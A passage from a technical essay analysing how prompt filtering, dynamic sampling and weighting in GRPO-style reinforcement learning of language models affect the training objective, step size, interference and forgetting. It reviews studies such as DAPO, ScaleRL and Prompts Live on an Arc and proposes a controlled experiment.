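The reversible rule maximises the average of $\min(p,0.7)$, which peaks at $t=0.548$. The permanent rule has no such objective, because its update can differ between runs at the same parameters and so cannot be the gradient of any function of those parameters. At $t=0.6$, for example, the update increases $t$ if the run began at $t=0.1$ and has discarded prompt B, but decreases $t$ if the run began at $t=0.6$ and still has both prompts.

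Weights that depend only on the current parameters may also lack an objective. Write the average update as $u=\sum_x d_0(x)\,w_x\nabla p_x$. If $u$ is the gradient of a smooth function, its derivatives must be symmetric: the change in component $j$ as parameter $i$ varies must equal the change in component $i$ as parameter $j$ varies. The second derivatives of the pass rates cancel, which leaves the condition

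$$\sum_x d_0(x)\left(\frac{\partial w_x}{\partial\theta_i}\frac{\partial p_x}{\partial\theta_j}-\frac{\partial w_x}{\partial\theta_j}\frac{\partial p_x}{\partial\theta_i}\right)=0.$$

If a prompt's weight depends only on its own current pass rate, then $\partial w_x/\partial\theta_i=w'(p_x)\,\partial p_x/\partial\theta_i$, and the two products in the bracket are equal. This agrees with the function $F$ constructed earlier for such weights.

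Weights that depend on other prompts may or may not correspond to an objective. The variance of pass rates, an example from Sun and colleagues described earlier, is a utility whose gradient weights each prompt using the average over all prompts. Selection by rank, however, has no underlying objective. Suppose a recipe trains on whichever of two prompts has the higher $p(1-p)$, and each prompt has its own parameter. One pass rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the other from 0.6 to 0.8. An underlying objective would rise by the same amount whichever prompt improved first, but the rise implied by the recipe's weights depends on the order.

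If the harder prompt's pass rate rises first, from 0.2 to 0.4, the rule selects the easier prompt throughout, so the improvement adds nothing to the total. When the easier prompt's pass rate then rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the rule selects the harder prompt, so this improvement adds nothing either. In the opposite order, the rule selects each prompt while its pass rate is rising, and the total is 0.4. No objective exists, because the total at the same end point is either 0 or 0.4, depending on the order.

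Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, applied the symmetry test to a similar update from older reinforcement learning. Many algorithms for multi-step tasks discount later rewards but omit one of the discount factors that the theory calls for. The resulting update sums the gradients of the states' values, each multiplied by a weight that depends on how often the policy visits that state. This has the same form as prompt weighting, with states in place of prompts. Nota and Thomas give a two-decision task for which no function has this update as its gradient.

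In another of their examples, exact updates lead to the worst possible policy. A single parameter controls the choice in every state, and the update gives too much weight to a state where the immediately rewarding choice is the wrong one overall. The total reward approaches −99, although the opposite policy would earn +99. Any continuous update to a single parameter is the derivative of some function, so an update can have an objective that is not a sensible one.

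The rank-based weighting that Sun and colleagues recommend depends on a record of recent pass rates, so its objective changes from one update to the next. If that record always matched the current pass rates exactly, the utility would be constant and its gradient would be zero. The weights would still be positive, however, and the update would generally not be zero, so it could not be the gradient of the utility.

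They also reject maximum likelihood as a general justification for the logarithm, because its classical guarantees assume that a fixed population generates the data. They object to regret criteria for the same reason, since those assume a fixed prompt distribution.

### How often the filter is updated

Even when an objective exists, training may not improve it. Research on self-paced learning, an older method that trains on easy examples first, shows conditions under which it does. The method alternates between selecting the examples whose loss is below a threshold $\lambda$ and fitting the model to them. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, prove that for a fixed $\lambda$ this procedure reduces the sum of $\min(\ell,\lambda)$, where $\ell$ is an example's loss. This capped loss is flat above $\lambda$, so very hard or mislabelled examples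 have no influence.

Their proof relies on the capped loss being concave, so a tangent line never lies below it. Fitting the selected examples minimises a sum of such tangents. This sum is an upper bound that equals the total capped loss at the current parameters, so minimising it cannot raise that loss. *Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory* (2018) derives the concave objective for the general method. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) proves that the procedure converges to critical points under fairly weak conditions, whereas the earlier analysis had shown only that the objective keeps falling.

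Excluding easy prompts gives a convex function of the loss instead of a concave one. If the loss $\ell$ is the failure rate $1-p$, ignoring prompts with a failure rate of 0.3 or less amounts to minimising $\max(\ell,0.3)$. The tangents of this function lie below it, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In the two-prompt example, the recipe selects only A at $t=0.1$. Training on A to completion takes $t$ to 1 and lowers the average of $\min(p,0.7)$ from 0.40 to 0.35. At $t=1$ the recipe selects only B, which takes $t$ to 0, and the next round takes it back to 1. If the recipe filters again after every small step, $t$ settles at 0.548. If it trains each selection to completion, $t$ keeps alternating between 0 and 1. Filtering between training stages, as the Skywork and Mistral teams did, lies between these two cases.

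*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of feedback for models whose predictions change the data they later meet. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. In the paper's terms, a model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data distribution it induces, so that retraining would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is judged on the distribution it induces.

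A biased coin shows the difference. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\frac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\frac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, so a more confident prediction also makes the coin more biased. Under squared loss,

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, the stable value is 0.25 and the optimal value is 0.33. The optimal model is overconfident because overconfidence makes the outcome easier to predict.

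Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution responds only mildly to changes in the model. With a further smoothness condition on the loss, stable and optimal points also lie close together. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) notes that without such conditions, retraining is not a reliable way to find optimal points. A hard threshold violates the condition on the distribution, since a tiny change in $t$ around 0.548 adds or removes half the dataset. In the two-prompt example with a threshold of 0.7, no value of $t$ is stable in the strict sense, so training each selection to completion never converges.

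The comparison is limited because the bank and the training team care about different distributions. The bank faces the borrowers that its predictions help to create, so it cares about loss on the induced distribution. A training team cares about $d_0$ and uses the filtered batch only to improve on it. It would be a mistake to judge a model by its own filtered batch. Under a rule that drops prompts with pass rates below 0.2, a model could raise its average by getting worse at a prompt it solves 25% of the time, because that prompt would then be dropped. The optimum of the stated objective is therefore a third point, which need not be stable or optimal in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues.

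### Large networks that can fit every example

How closely a large network resembles an expressive policy is partly an empirical question. In supervised learning, networks often fit their training data perfectly, so fitting one example well doesn't require fitting another less well. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weighting the examples still matters in that case. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs for 1,000 passes through the data, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but by the end the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

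Removing examples had a lasting effect. Networks trained on fewer images of one class assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This somewhat supports treating exclusion as different in kind from a small positive weight, although removing images also removes information about what the class looks like.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, bounded positive weights change how fast training converges but not the boundary it approaches. If part of the data is not separable, the weights determine the solution on that part. By analogy, weighting prompts would affect the final result only where the model cannot do well on all of them at once.

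*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) traces the fading effect to the loss function. The usual losses fall exponentially as a prediction becomes more confident, so multiplying them by a constant weight makes little difference. With a loss that falls more slowly, the weights had a lasting effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the weighted standard loss.

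In Bay and Yearick's simplified model, expected reward also has an exponential tail, meaning that a prompt's failure rate eventually falls exponentially as its parameter grows. Late in training, after $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, a prompt with weight $w$ has a failure rate of roughly $1/(\eta wT)$. A prompt with a tenth of the weight therefore has ten times the failure rate, but both rates approach zero.

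Byrd and Lipton found that one common form of regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves for linear models and very wide networks that a broad class of weighting schemes reaches the same solution as unweighted training. It also proves that, for these models, regularisation does not help unless it is strong enough to significantly lower performance on the training data.

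These results describe what happens after very long training, and language models are seldom trained for that long. Byrd and Lipton had to train the language model BERT for over 100 passes through the data before the effect of extreme weights settled, whereas developers usually fine-tune it for three or four passes. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) therefore analyses the early phase, when weights do have an effect.

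*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) tests this directly in language-model pretraining. Every run used 30 billion tokens, with seven times as much general knowledge as mathematics, and only the rule for weighting the loss differed. Compared with equal weights, an adaptive rule raised the final score by 12.13 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.84 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

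Reinforcement learning runs can also stop well short of the limit. Li, Chen and colleagues' run, for example, still had all-wrong groups late in training. Even if a network could eventually solve every training prompt, the weights on the prompts would affect which ones it had solved when the run stopped.

### Interference and forgetting in language models

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give a way to measure competition between prompts. Two prompts interfere negatively if their pass-rate gradients have a negative inner product, because a small step that raises one pass rate then lowers the other. With $J$ for expected reward without a penalty, define a prompt's agreement score as $a(x)=\langle\nabla p_x,\nabla J\rangle$. For an update with weights $w(x)$,

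$$\langle u,\nabla J\rangle=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\big[w(x)\,a(x)\big].$$

If this average is negative, a small enough step lowers expected reward. With equal weights, the average is the squared length of $\nabla J$, so it is never negative. Unequal weights can make it negative if they favour prompts with negative scores. In the two-prompt example, A's agreement score turns negative once $t$ passes 0.5, and after that every update without B lowers expected reward.

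Barakat and colleagues study training for pass@$k$, which weights each prompt by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. They computed gradients for the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter model on 464 MATH problems that it solved more than 85% of the time and 86 that it solved less than 10% of the time. The hard problems mostly had negative scores and the easy ones positive scores. The average was positive with equal weights and negative with the pass@$k$ weights. A filter that excluded the easy problems would have left only the 86 hard ones, and training on those would probably have lowered the average over all 550. However, the selection left out every problem of medium difficulty, which a filter would normally keep.

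They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs of 500 steps. On 500 problems not used in training, pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points while the accuracy of a single answer fell by 2.40 points, from 70.1% to 67.7%. The angle between the two gradients became obtuse early in training and stayed obtuse. These changes are measured against the starting model, so they do not show how training on expected reward would have compared.

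The weighting is also much stronger than most of those considered so far. In the earlier example, with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.05, pass@8 would make the hard prompt contribute 17 times as much as the easier one, compared with 1.9 times for the logarithm. The result shows that reweighting can make an update lower expected reward, but it doesn't show that a typical filter does so.

Cheng and colleagues found interference without any filter. The starting model could solve every problem in their easy set fairly often, but some of these problems ended with pass rates close to zero. Progress was more even when they sampled 128 answers per problem instead of 8 and kept the total number of answers the same. They conclude that larger groups reduce interference, which would help explain why more answers per problem can improve results more than extra updates.

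In their experiments with different mixtures, training only on problems that the model had failed 128 times out of 128 caused severe forgetting on easier ones. When half the training problems had starting pass rates of 0.3 to 0.6, most of this forgetting disappeared, though results on the hard problems got slightly worse. Replacing half of those easier problems with very easy ones, with pass rates of 0.6 to 0.9, did not help and sometimes hurt results on both the easy and the hard problems. A filter that removes every problem the model can already solve therefore risks causing forgetting, but these results also give a reason to limit the number of very easy prompts.

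*POPE* (2026) reports interference in the other direction. It describes an obstacle to training on mixtures of easy and hard problems called "ray interference", in which progress on some problems holds back learning on others. Neither pass@$k$ training nor several methods for encouraging exploration removed it. The paper leaves open what determines how severe the interference is and whether one could predict it before a run.

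*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) finds that models also get worse at prompts they had mastered while training continues on the same distribution. Sampling several answers per prompt reveals partial losses that a single right-or-wrong check would miss. The paper's method, ReMind, revisits mastered prompts during training to find and repair such losses.

In recipes that exclude solved prompts, occasionally regrading those prompts would address the same problem by making the exclusion reversible. In the two-prompt example with a threshold of 0.9, this change alone would raise the final average from 54.5% to 62.5%, the best that any value of $t$ can achieve.

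## What controlled comparisons show

If filtering changes only the step size, it can speed up training but should not change which model is best under the objective. Testing this requires comparing runs with and without filtering at the same number of updates, at the same number of generated answers, and after both have stopped improving.

The first view gives the most precise predictions. With plain gradient steps, dynamic sampling moves the model $1/Z$ times as far per update as plain GRPO, where $Z$ is the share of mixed groups, but it also generates $1/Z$ times as many answers. It should therefore be ahead after the same number of updates and level after the same number of generated answers. With Adam and very noisy gradients, the useful part of each step grows only by a factor of about $1/\sqrt Z$. If 41% of groups are mixed, plain GRPO would then make about 1.6 times as much progress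 per generated answer.

| View | Equal updates | Equal generated answers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the step changes | Dynamic sampling ahead, unless steps were already too large | Level, or plain GRPO ahead | Same optimum |
| Balance with other loss terms changes | No effect without a KL or entropy term | No effect without such a term | Higher reward and more distance from the reference if there is a penalty |
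| Filtering starves some prompts | Dynamic sampling behind on hard and nearly solved prompts | Further behind | Lower pass rates on those prompts |
| Selection changes the objective | Depends on which prompts the test contains | Depends on the test | Different trade-offs where prompts compete |

The last row is about band filters and history-based exclusion, because dynamic sampling does not change the objective when the loss has only a reward term.

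### Adding dynamic sampling to a finished recipe

The best-known result comes from *DAPO*, which added techniques one at a time when training Qwen2.5-32B. It reports the model's average score over 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Answers cut off at the length limit left out of the loss | 36 |
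| Higher upper clipping limit added | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for very long answers added | 41 |
| Loss averaged over tokens | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling added | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brings the largest single gain, eight of the twenty points. This gain is too large to be luck in the test attempts, because with 960 attempts the standard error of each score is at most 1.6 points. But the table gives only one score per recipe and doesn't show how much scores vary between repeated training runs. It also shows dynamic sampling only on top of the other four techniques, so the gain might be smaller without them.

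*DAPO* reports that training with dynamic sampling "achieves the same performance faster" and needs fewer steps to converge. The learning curves behind this claim come from a baseline setting, whereas the table adds dynamic sampling to an almost complete recipe, so the two results need not conflict. If the run that scored 42 had not yet levelled off, faster learning alone could explain some or all of the eight-point gain. *DAPO* does not report how long each run in the table lasted.

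It also reports that the final reward on the training set often has little correlation with validation accuracy. Learning the training problems faster therefore does not guarantee a better score on AIME.

According to *DAPO*, dynamic sampling did not significantly affect total training time. In Khatri and colleagues' asynchronous system, however, each generator had to fill its own share of the batch, so a generator with many unanimous groups could delay the others. When they compared the DAPO recipe with ScaleRL, they therefore generated 1,280 answers per update and dropped the unanimous groups, which still left more than the 768 answers in a full ScaleRL batch. They say refilling has a similar effect to using a larger batch, but they did not test refilling itself.

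### Speed and final performance in ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues tried to separate speed from final performance by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The pass rates come from 1,000 randomly chosen problems held out from Polaris-53K, the mathematics dataset used for training, so they are close to expected reward over the original prompt distribution.

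The ScaleRL study first changed one part of a baseline recipe at a time, training an 8-billion-parameter model for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Dropping unanimous groups raised the fitted ceiling, and so did permanently removing prompts with a pass rate of at least 0.9. After combining the best choices into the ScaleRL recipe, the study reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceilings now agreed to within 0.02, the margin of error estimated from three repeated ScaleRL runs. One of these variants kept unanimous groups, but none kept the easy prompts, so only the shorter runs support the result for permanent removal.

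The short runs are much weaker evidence about the ceiling. With the values fitted to ScaleRL, $C_{\text{mid}}=2542$ and $B=1.92$, a run achieves 70% of its eventual gain by 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. A short run that only learns faster can therefore look as if it has a higher ceiling. For example, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in a short test but made little difference in the long runs.

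Instability is another possible cause. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers exceeded the length limit. A change that delayed the instability could raise the fitted ceiling without affecting what a stable run would achieve.

The long runs do not rule out an improvement of one or two percentage points from dropping prompts, because the margin of error is 0.02. ScaleRL also had the steepest fitted curve of all the variants, which suggests that dropping prompts made training somewhat more efficient, but Khatri and colleagues could not estimate a reliable margin of error for steepness.

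Even a clear difference in the ceiling would not refute the first view, because dynamic sampling reduces noise, and less noise can improve the final score without moving the optimum. With a constant learning rate, noisy updates keep pushing the model away from an optimum it has nearly reached. A larger batch also reduces noise, and increasing the ScaleRL batch from 768 to 2,048 answers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, although reaching half the gain then took 4.3 times as much compute.

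### Why dropping could matter without a KL penalty

The effect of dropping prompts is harder to explain, because dropping generates no extra answers. The ScaleRL loss also has no KL penalty, so dropping changes only the scale of each batch's gradient, and Adam removes most of a constant change in scale.

Two details of Adam could make the scale matter, but neither seems important here. The optimiser adds a small constant to its denominator, which can dominate when gradients are tiny, but Khatri and colleagues set this constant to $10^{-15}$, far below the common $10^{-8}$. They also used weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero independently of the gradient, but at their learning rate it would shrink the parameters by only about 0.004% over the 7,400 updates of their longest run.

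A change in scale that grows during training does affect Adam's step size. With its usual settings, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly 1,000 updates. Suppose the share of mixed groups halves every 2,000 updates and noise dominates the gradients. If zero-advantage groups are kept, gradients shrink, so Adam divides by an average that is too large and its steps are about 81% of normal size. If those groups are dropped, gradients grow and the steps are about 116% of normal size. Dropping would then make each step 1.4 times as long. The short ScaleRL tests lasted about 2,700 updates, long enough for such a difference to appear. Comparing the two versions at several learning rates would show whether it explains the result.

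The change was also weaker in the long runs. ScaleRL, unlike the recipe the short tests started from, divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which offsets part of the increase in scale.

Permanently removing easy prompts also changes which prompts fill each batch. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.98 and the other half 0.5. With 16 answers per prompt, a batch of 48 prompts contains about 31 mixed groups before the easy half is removed and 48 afterwards. The recipe gets 57% more mixed groups from the same number of answers, but it stops training on half the dataset. The short test cannot separate the benefit of the extra mixed groups from the effect of dropping those prompts.

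It also left little time for forgetting to appear, because one pass through the data took about 1,500 GPU-hours and removal began only in the second pass. ScaleRL kept improving on held-out problems in a 100,000 GPU-hour run that used the rule throughout, so permanent removal is compatible with long, stable training. But there was no matching run that kept the easy prompts, so we can't tell whether removal helped. An average over all held-out problems could also hide a decline on the easiest ones.

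### Comparisons at equal updates

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found no benefit from dynamic sampling. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with groups of eight answers on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With dynamic sampling, accuracy peaked around step 75 and then trailed the run without it. Each step also took over 25% longer.

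Lian's explanation is wrong. Lian claims that the filter removes the correct answers to a prompt, so the best remaining wrong answer gets a positive advantage. But dynamic sampling removes whole groups and leaves the others intact. With right-or-wrong rewards, the wrong answers in a mixed group always have negative advantages. These experiments also rewarded format, so a well-formatted wrong answer could beat its group's average, but that would happen without the filter too.

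Lian also notes that dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not accuracy, and takes this as a sign that the objective had become misaligned with the task. A simpler explanation is that unanimous groups contribute zeros to the average, so removing them raises a positive average even if the model is unchanged.

The accuracy result does not depend on these explanations, but it is a limited test. The extra time suggests that the filter had a fairly small effect on the batches. If generation took half of each step, for example, 25% more time would mean generating 50% more answers, which implies that two-thirds of groups were mixed. Lian also tested transfer to four general benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics, but the results table includes no run with dynamic sampling. Lian mentions using an entropy bonus in the experiments but lists DAPO as having none. If the bonus was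 active, dynamic sampling also removed the gradient it would have produced on unanimous groups.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* provides a larger comparison, with three models and three training runs per method, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Each run made 300 updates with 256 prompts and groups of eight answers. The comparison includes GRESO, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in *Act Only When It Pays*. GRESO skips some prompts that recently produced unanimous groups, then fills the batch with mixed groups, as dynamic sampling does. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the number of generated answers relative to GRPO in brackets.

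| Model | GRPO | GRESO | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.8% | 35.8% (1.97) | 36.5% (2.94) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1% | 45.2% (1.71) | 45.7% (2.41) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.3% | 47.3% (1.83) | 48.0% (2.63) |

Dynamic sampling scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than GRPO. Based on the spread between training runs, each gain is more than five standard errors, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. With the 7-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling beat GRPO on all six benchmarks, including by 1.5 points on MATH500, the easiest, and by 2.2 on AIME 2024. This counts against the third view, although the benchmarks do not group problems by how often the model solved them before training.

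Because of the extra answers, training the 7-billion-parameter model took 41.6 hours with dynamic sampling, compared with 19.8 hours with GRPO. With as many answers as dynamic sampling used, GRPO could have made about 720 updates in roughly 48 hours. The main results stop at 300 updates for every method, so they do not show which method would have been ahead if both had generated the same number of answers, or whether GRPO would eventually have caught up.

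### A partial test of step size and noise

*Prompts Live on an Arc* also reports GRPO runs with changes to batch size, group size and learning rate. These runs come closer to testing the first view.

| Run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answers per update, relative to standard GRPO | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, doubled learning rate | 1 | 43.9% |
| GRPO, twice as many prompts | 2 | 44.6% |
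| GRPO, 16 answers per prompt | 2 | 44.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, half-size batch | About 1.2 | 45.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, standard batch | 2.41 | 45.7% |

How much generation it took to fill the half-size batch was not reported, so the table gives an estimate, assuming the same number of answers per mixed group as in the standard run.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the first view. With 47% of groups mixed, doubling GRPO's batch gives it about 240 mixed groups per update, nearly as many as dynamic sampling's 256, but closes only a third of the gap. Dynamic sampling with a half-size batch has only 128 mixed groups, yet it scores half a point higher than GRPO with the doubled batch. Raising the learning rate alone does not help GRPO.

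The algebra shows that the average direction of the gradient at a given set of parameters does not change, so the explanation probably lies in how the optimiser uses the gradients. GRPO's steps may shrink as the number of mixed groups falls, as in the Adam example above. The mini-batches may also matter, because each standard batch feeds four optimiser steps of 64 prompts each. The paper does not report whether the mini-batches grew when the batch doubled. If they did not, GRPO took twice as many optimiser steps per update, but each was as noisy as before.

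The tests also changed batch size and learning rate separately, whereas with plain gradient steps, matching dynamic sampling would mean increasing both by about 2.4 times. The paper does not report how much results varied between repeated runs for these extra settings. A substantial part of the gain therefore remains unexplained, but the results do not show that filtering itself caused it.

The comparison between GRESO and dynamic sampling comes closer to isolating the effect of prompt choice. Both methods fill every batch with mixed groups and use the same learning rate and number of updates, but GRESO scored 0.5 to 0.7 points lower on all three models. Skipping prompts after unanimous groups reduces training on very hard and nearly solved prompts, including some that would have produced mixed groups on their next visit. The lower scores suggest that this hurts performance. On the 7-billion-parameter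 model, however, GRESO achieved about two-thirds of dynamic sampling's gain while generating half as many extra answers.

Shifting training towards prompts of middling difficulty does not always give worse results. KGPS, another baseline in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, predicts pass rates and favours prompts near 0.5. It matched dynamic sampling at 45.7% while generating no more answers than GRPO. On these benchmarks, changing the prompt distribution worked as well as generating 2.4 times as many answers. The benchmark average does not measure performance on the original training distribution.

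### Coverage, forgetting and transfer

The usual concern about narrowing is that a model can become more accurate in a single attempt while its pass@$k$ falls. In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, the 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@16 was 66.3% with GRPO and 67.4% with dynamic sampling. On this measure, dynamic sampling did not cause narrowing relative to GRPO.

There is still reason to expect that it could. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a mixed group misses a rare correct method. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time, and 5% of all its answers use a rare but correct method. A group of eight answers is mixed 57% of the time, and 69% of those mixed groups contain no answer that uses the rare method. Updates from these groups can make the common method more likely and the rare one less likely. Dynamic sampling leaves the 69% unchanged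 but puts more mixed groups into each update, so it could speed up both learning and the narrowing towards common methods.

Their experiments with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B fit this account. Average pass@256 on mathematics was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. They attribute the high figure for groups of two to the model changing more slowly, because many of those groups are unanimous. Single-answer accuracy was lowest with groups of two, at 36.2%, and highest with groups of 32, at 39.2%.

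Plyusov and colleagues propose giving less weight to groups with many right answers, which raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% with groups of eight. To check whether smaller updates explained the improvement, they also ran ordinary GRPO with the learning rate lowered to match the average reduction in advantages. This alone raised pass@256 to 69.2%, more than four-fifths of the gain. On benchmarks outside mathematics, the lower learning rate explained much less of the gain. It raised pass@256 from 55.9% to 57.9%, while the new weighting raised it to 63.3%.

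Step size can therefore affect coverage a great deal even when the objective is unchanged. If a filtered run had lower pass@256 than an unfiltered one at the same learning rate, larger steps would be a plausible cause. Larger steps could also explain a difference in transfer, though in this experiment weighting seems to have affected transfer more than step size did.

Plyusov and colleagues also compared GRPO with the full DAPO recipe. On mathematics, DAPO's pass@256 was 5.2 points higher than GRPO's for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.0 points higher for Qwen3-4B-Base, but 5.7 points lower for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These figures do not isolate the effect of dynamic sampling, because the recipes also differ in clipping and in how they average the loss. The split between models does show that a result for one model family may not carry over to another.

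Pass@$k$ on benchmarks is too indirect a test of forgetting, because a model could improve on competition problems while failing some training prompts it used to solve. None of these comparisons retests the model on such prompts after a filter has excluded them, so the evidence on permanent removal omits the prompts on which performance is most likely to decline.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

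A better experiment would start with four versions of GRPO, all without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus:

1. Plain GRPO with a fixed number of prompts per update.
2. Dynamic sampling, which stops when it has enough mixed groups and averages over those groups.
3. The same sampling procedure, but with the unanimous groups kept and included in the denominator.
4. Dynamic sampling with permanent removal of prompts at a pass rate of 0.9.

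The second and third versions generate the same number of answers for a given model, and their gradients on any one batch differ only by a constant factor, so a difference in their results would come from the scale of the gradient. A difference between the first and third would come mainly from the number of answers. The second and fourth both have full batches of mixed groups, so comparing them would test the choice of prompts.

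The learning rates would need tuning so that each version changes the model by a similar amount per update. The KL divergence between the model before and after an update, on a fixed set of prompts, would measure that change directly. Equal learning rates would not be enough, for the reasons in the Adam example. Matching the average size of the advantages, as Plyusov and colleagues did, would not be enough either, because Adam cancels most of the effect of scaling all advantages by a constant but none of the effect of changing the learning rate. Running the first version for longer would provide the missing comparison at an equal number of generated answers, and continuing every version until its score levels off would test final performance.

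The evaluation should use a random sample of the original dataset, with both held-out and training prompts, including those the fourth version removed. Grouping the prompts by the starting model's pass rate over, say, 64 attempts would show which difficulty levels improve and which get worse. *Reinforce-Ada* includes such a breakdown, but without matched step sizes. Weighting each difficulty level by its share of the dataset would recover the stated objective. Regrading the same prompts throughout training would show whether the model later fails problems it once solved.

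If the first view is right, the second and third versions should give the same results at every difficulty level once their step sizes match. If the third view is right, dynamic sampling should do worse than plain GRPO on the hardest and easiest prompts. If permanent removal changes the outcome, the difference between the second and fourth versions should be clearest on the prompts the fourth version removed. Repeating the second and third versions with a KL penalty would test the second view, since only the third version would apply the penalty to unanimous groups.

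Such an experiment is feasible at the scale of existing studies. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, as in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, eight runs per version give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point. If each update took as many GPU-hours as in that study's dynamic-sampling runs, 32 runs of 300 updates would take about 10,700 GPU-hours, roughly a third of what the study used. Tuning the learning rates and training to convergence would take more compute, so a smaller model may be more practical for the longest runs.
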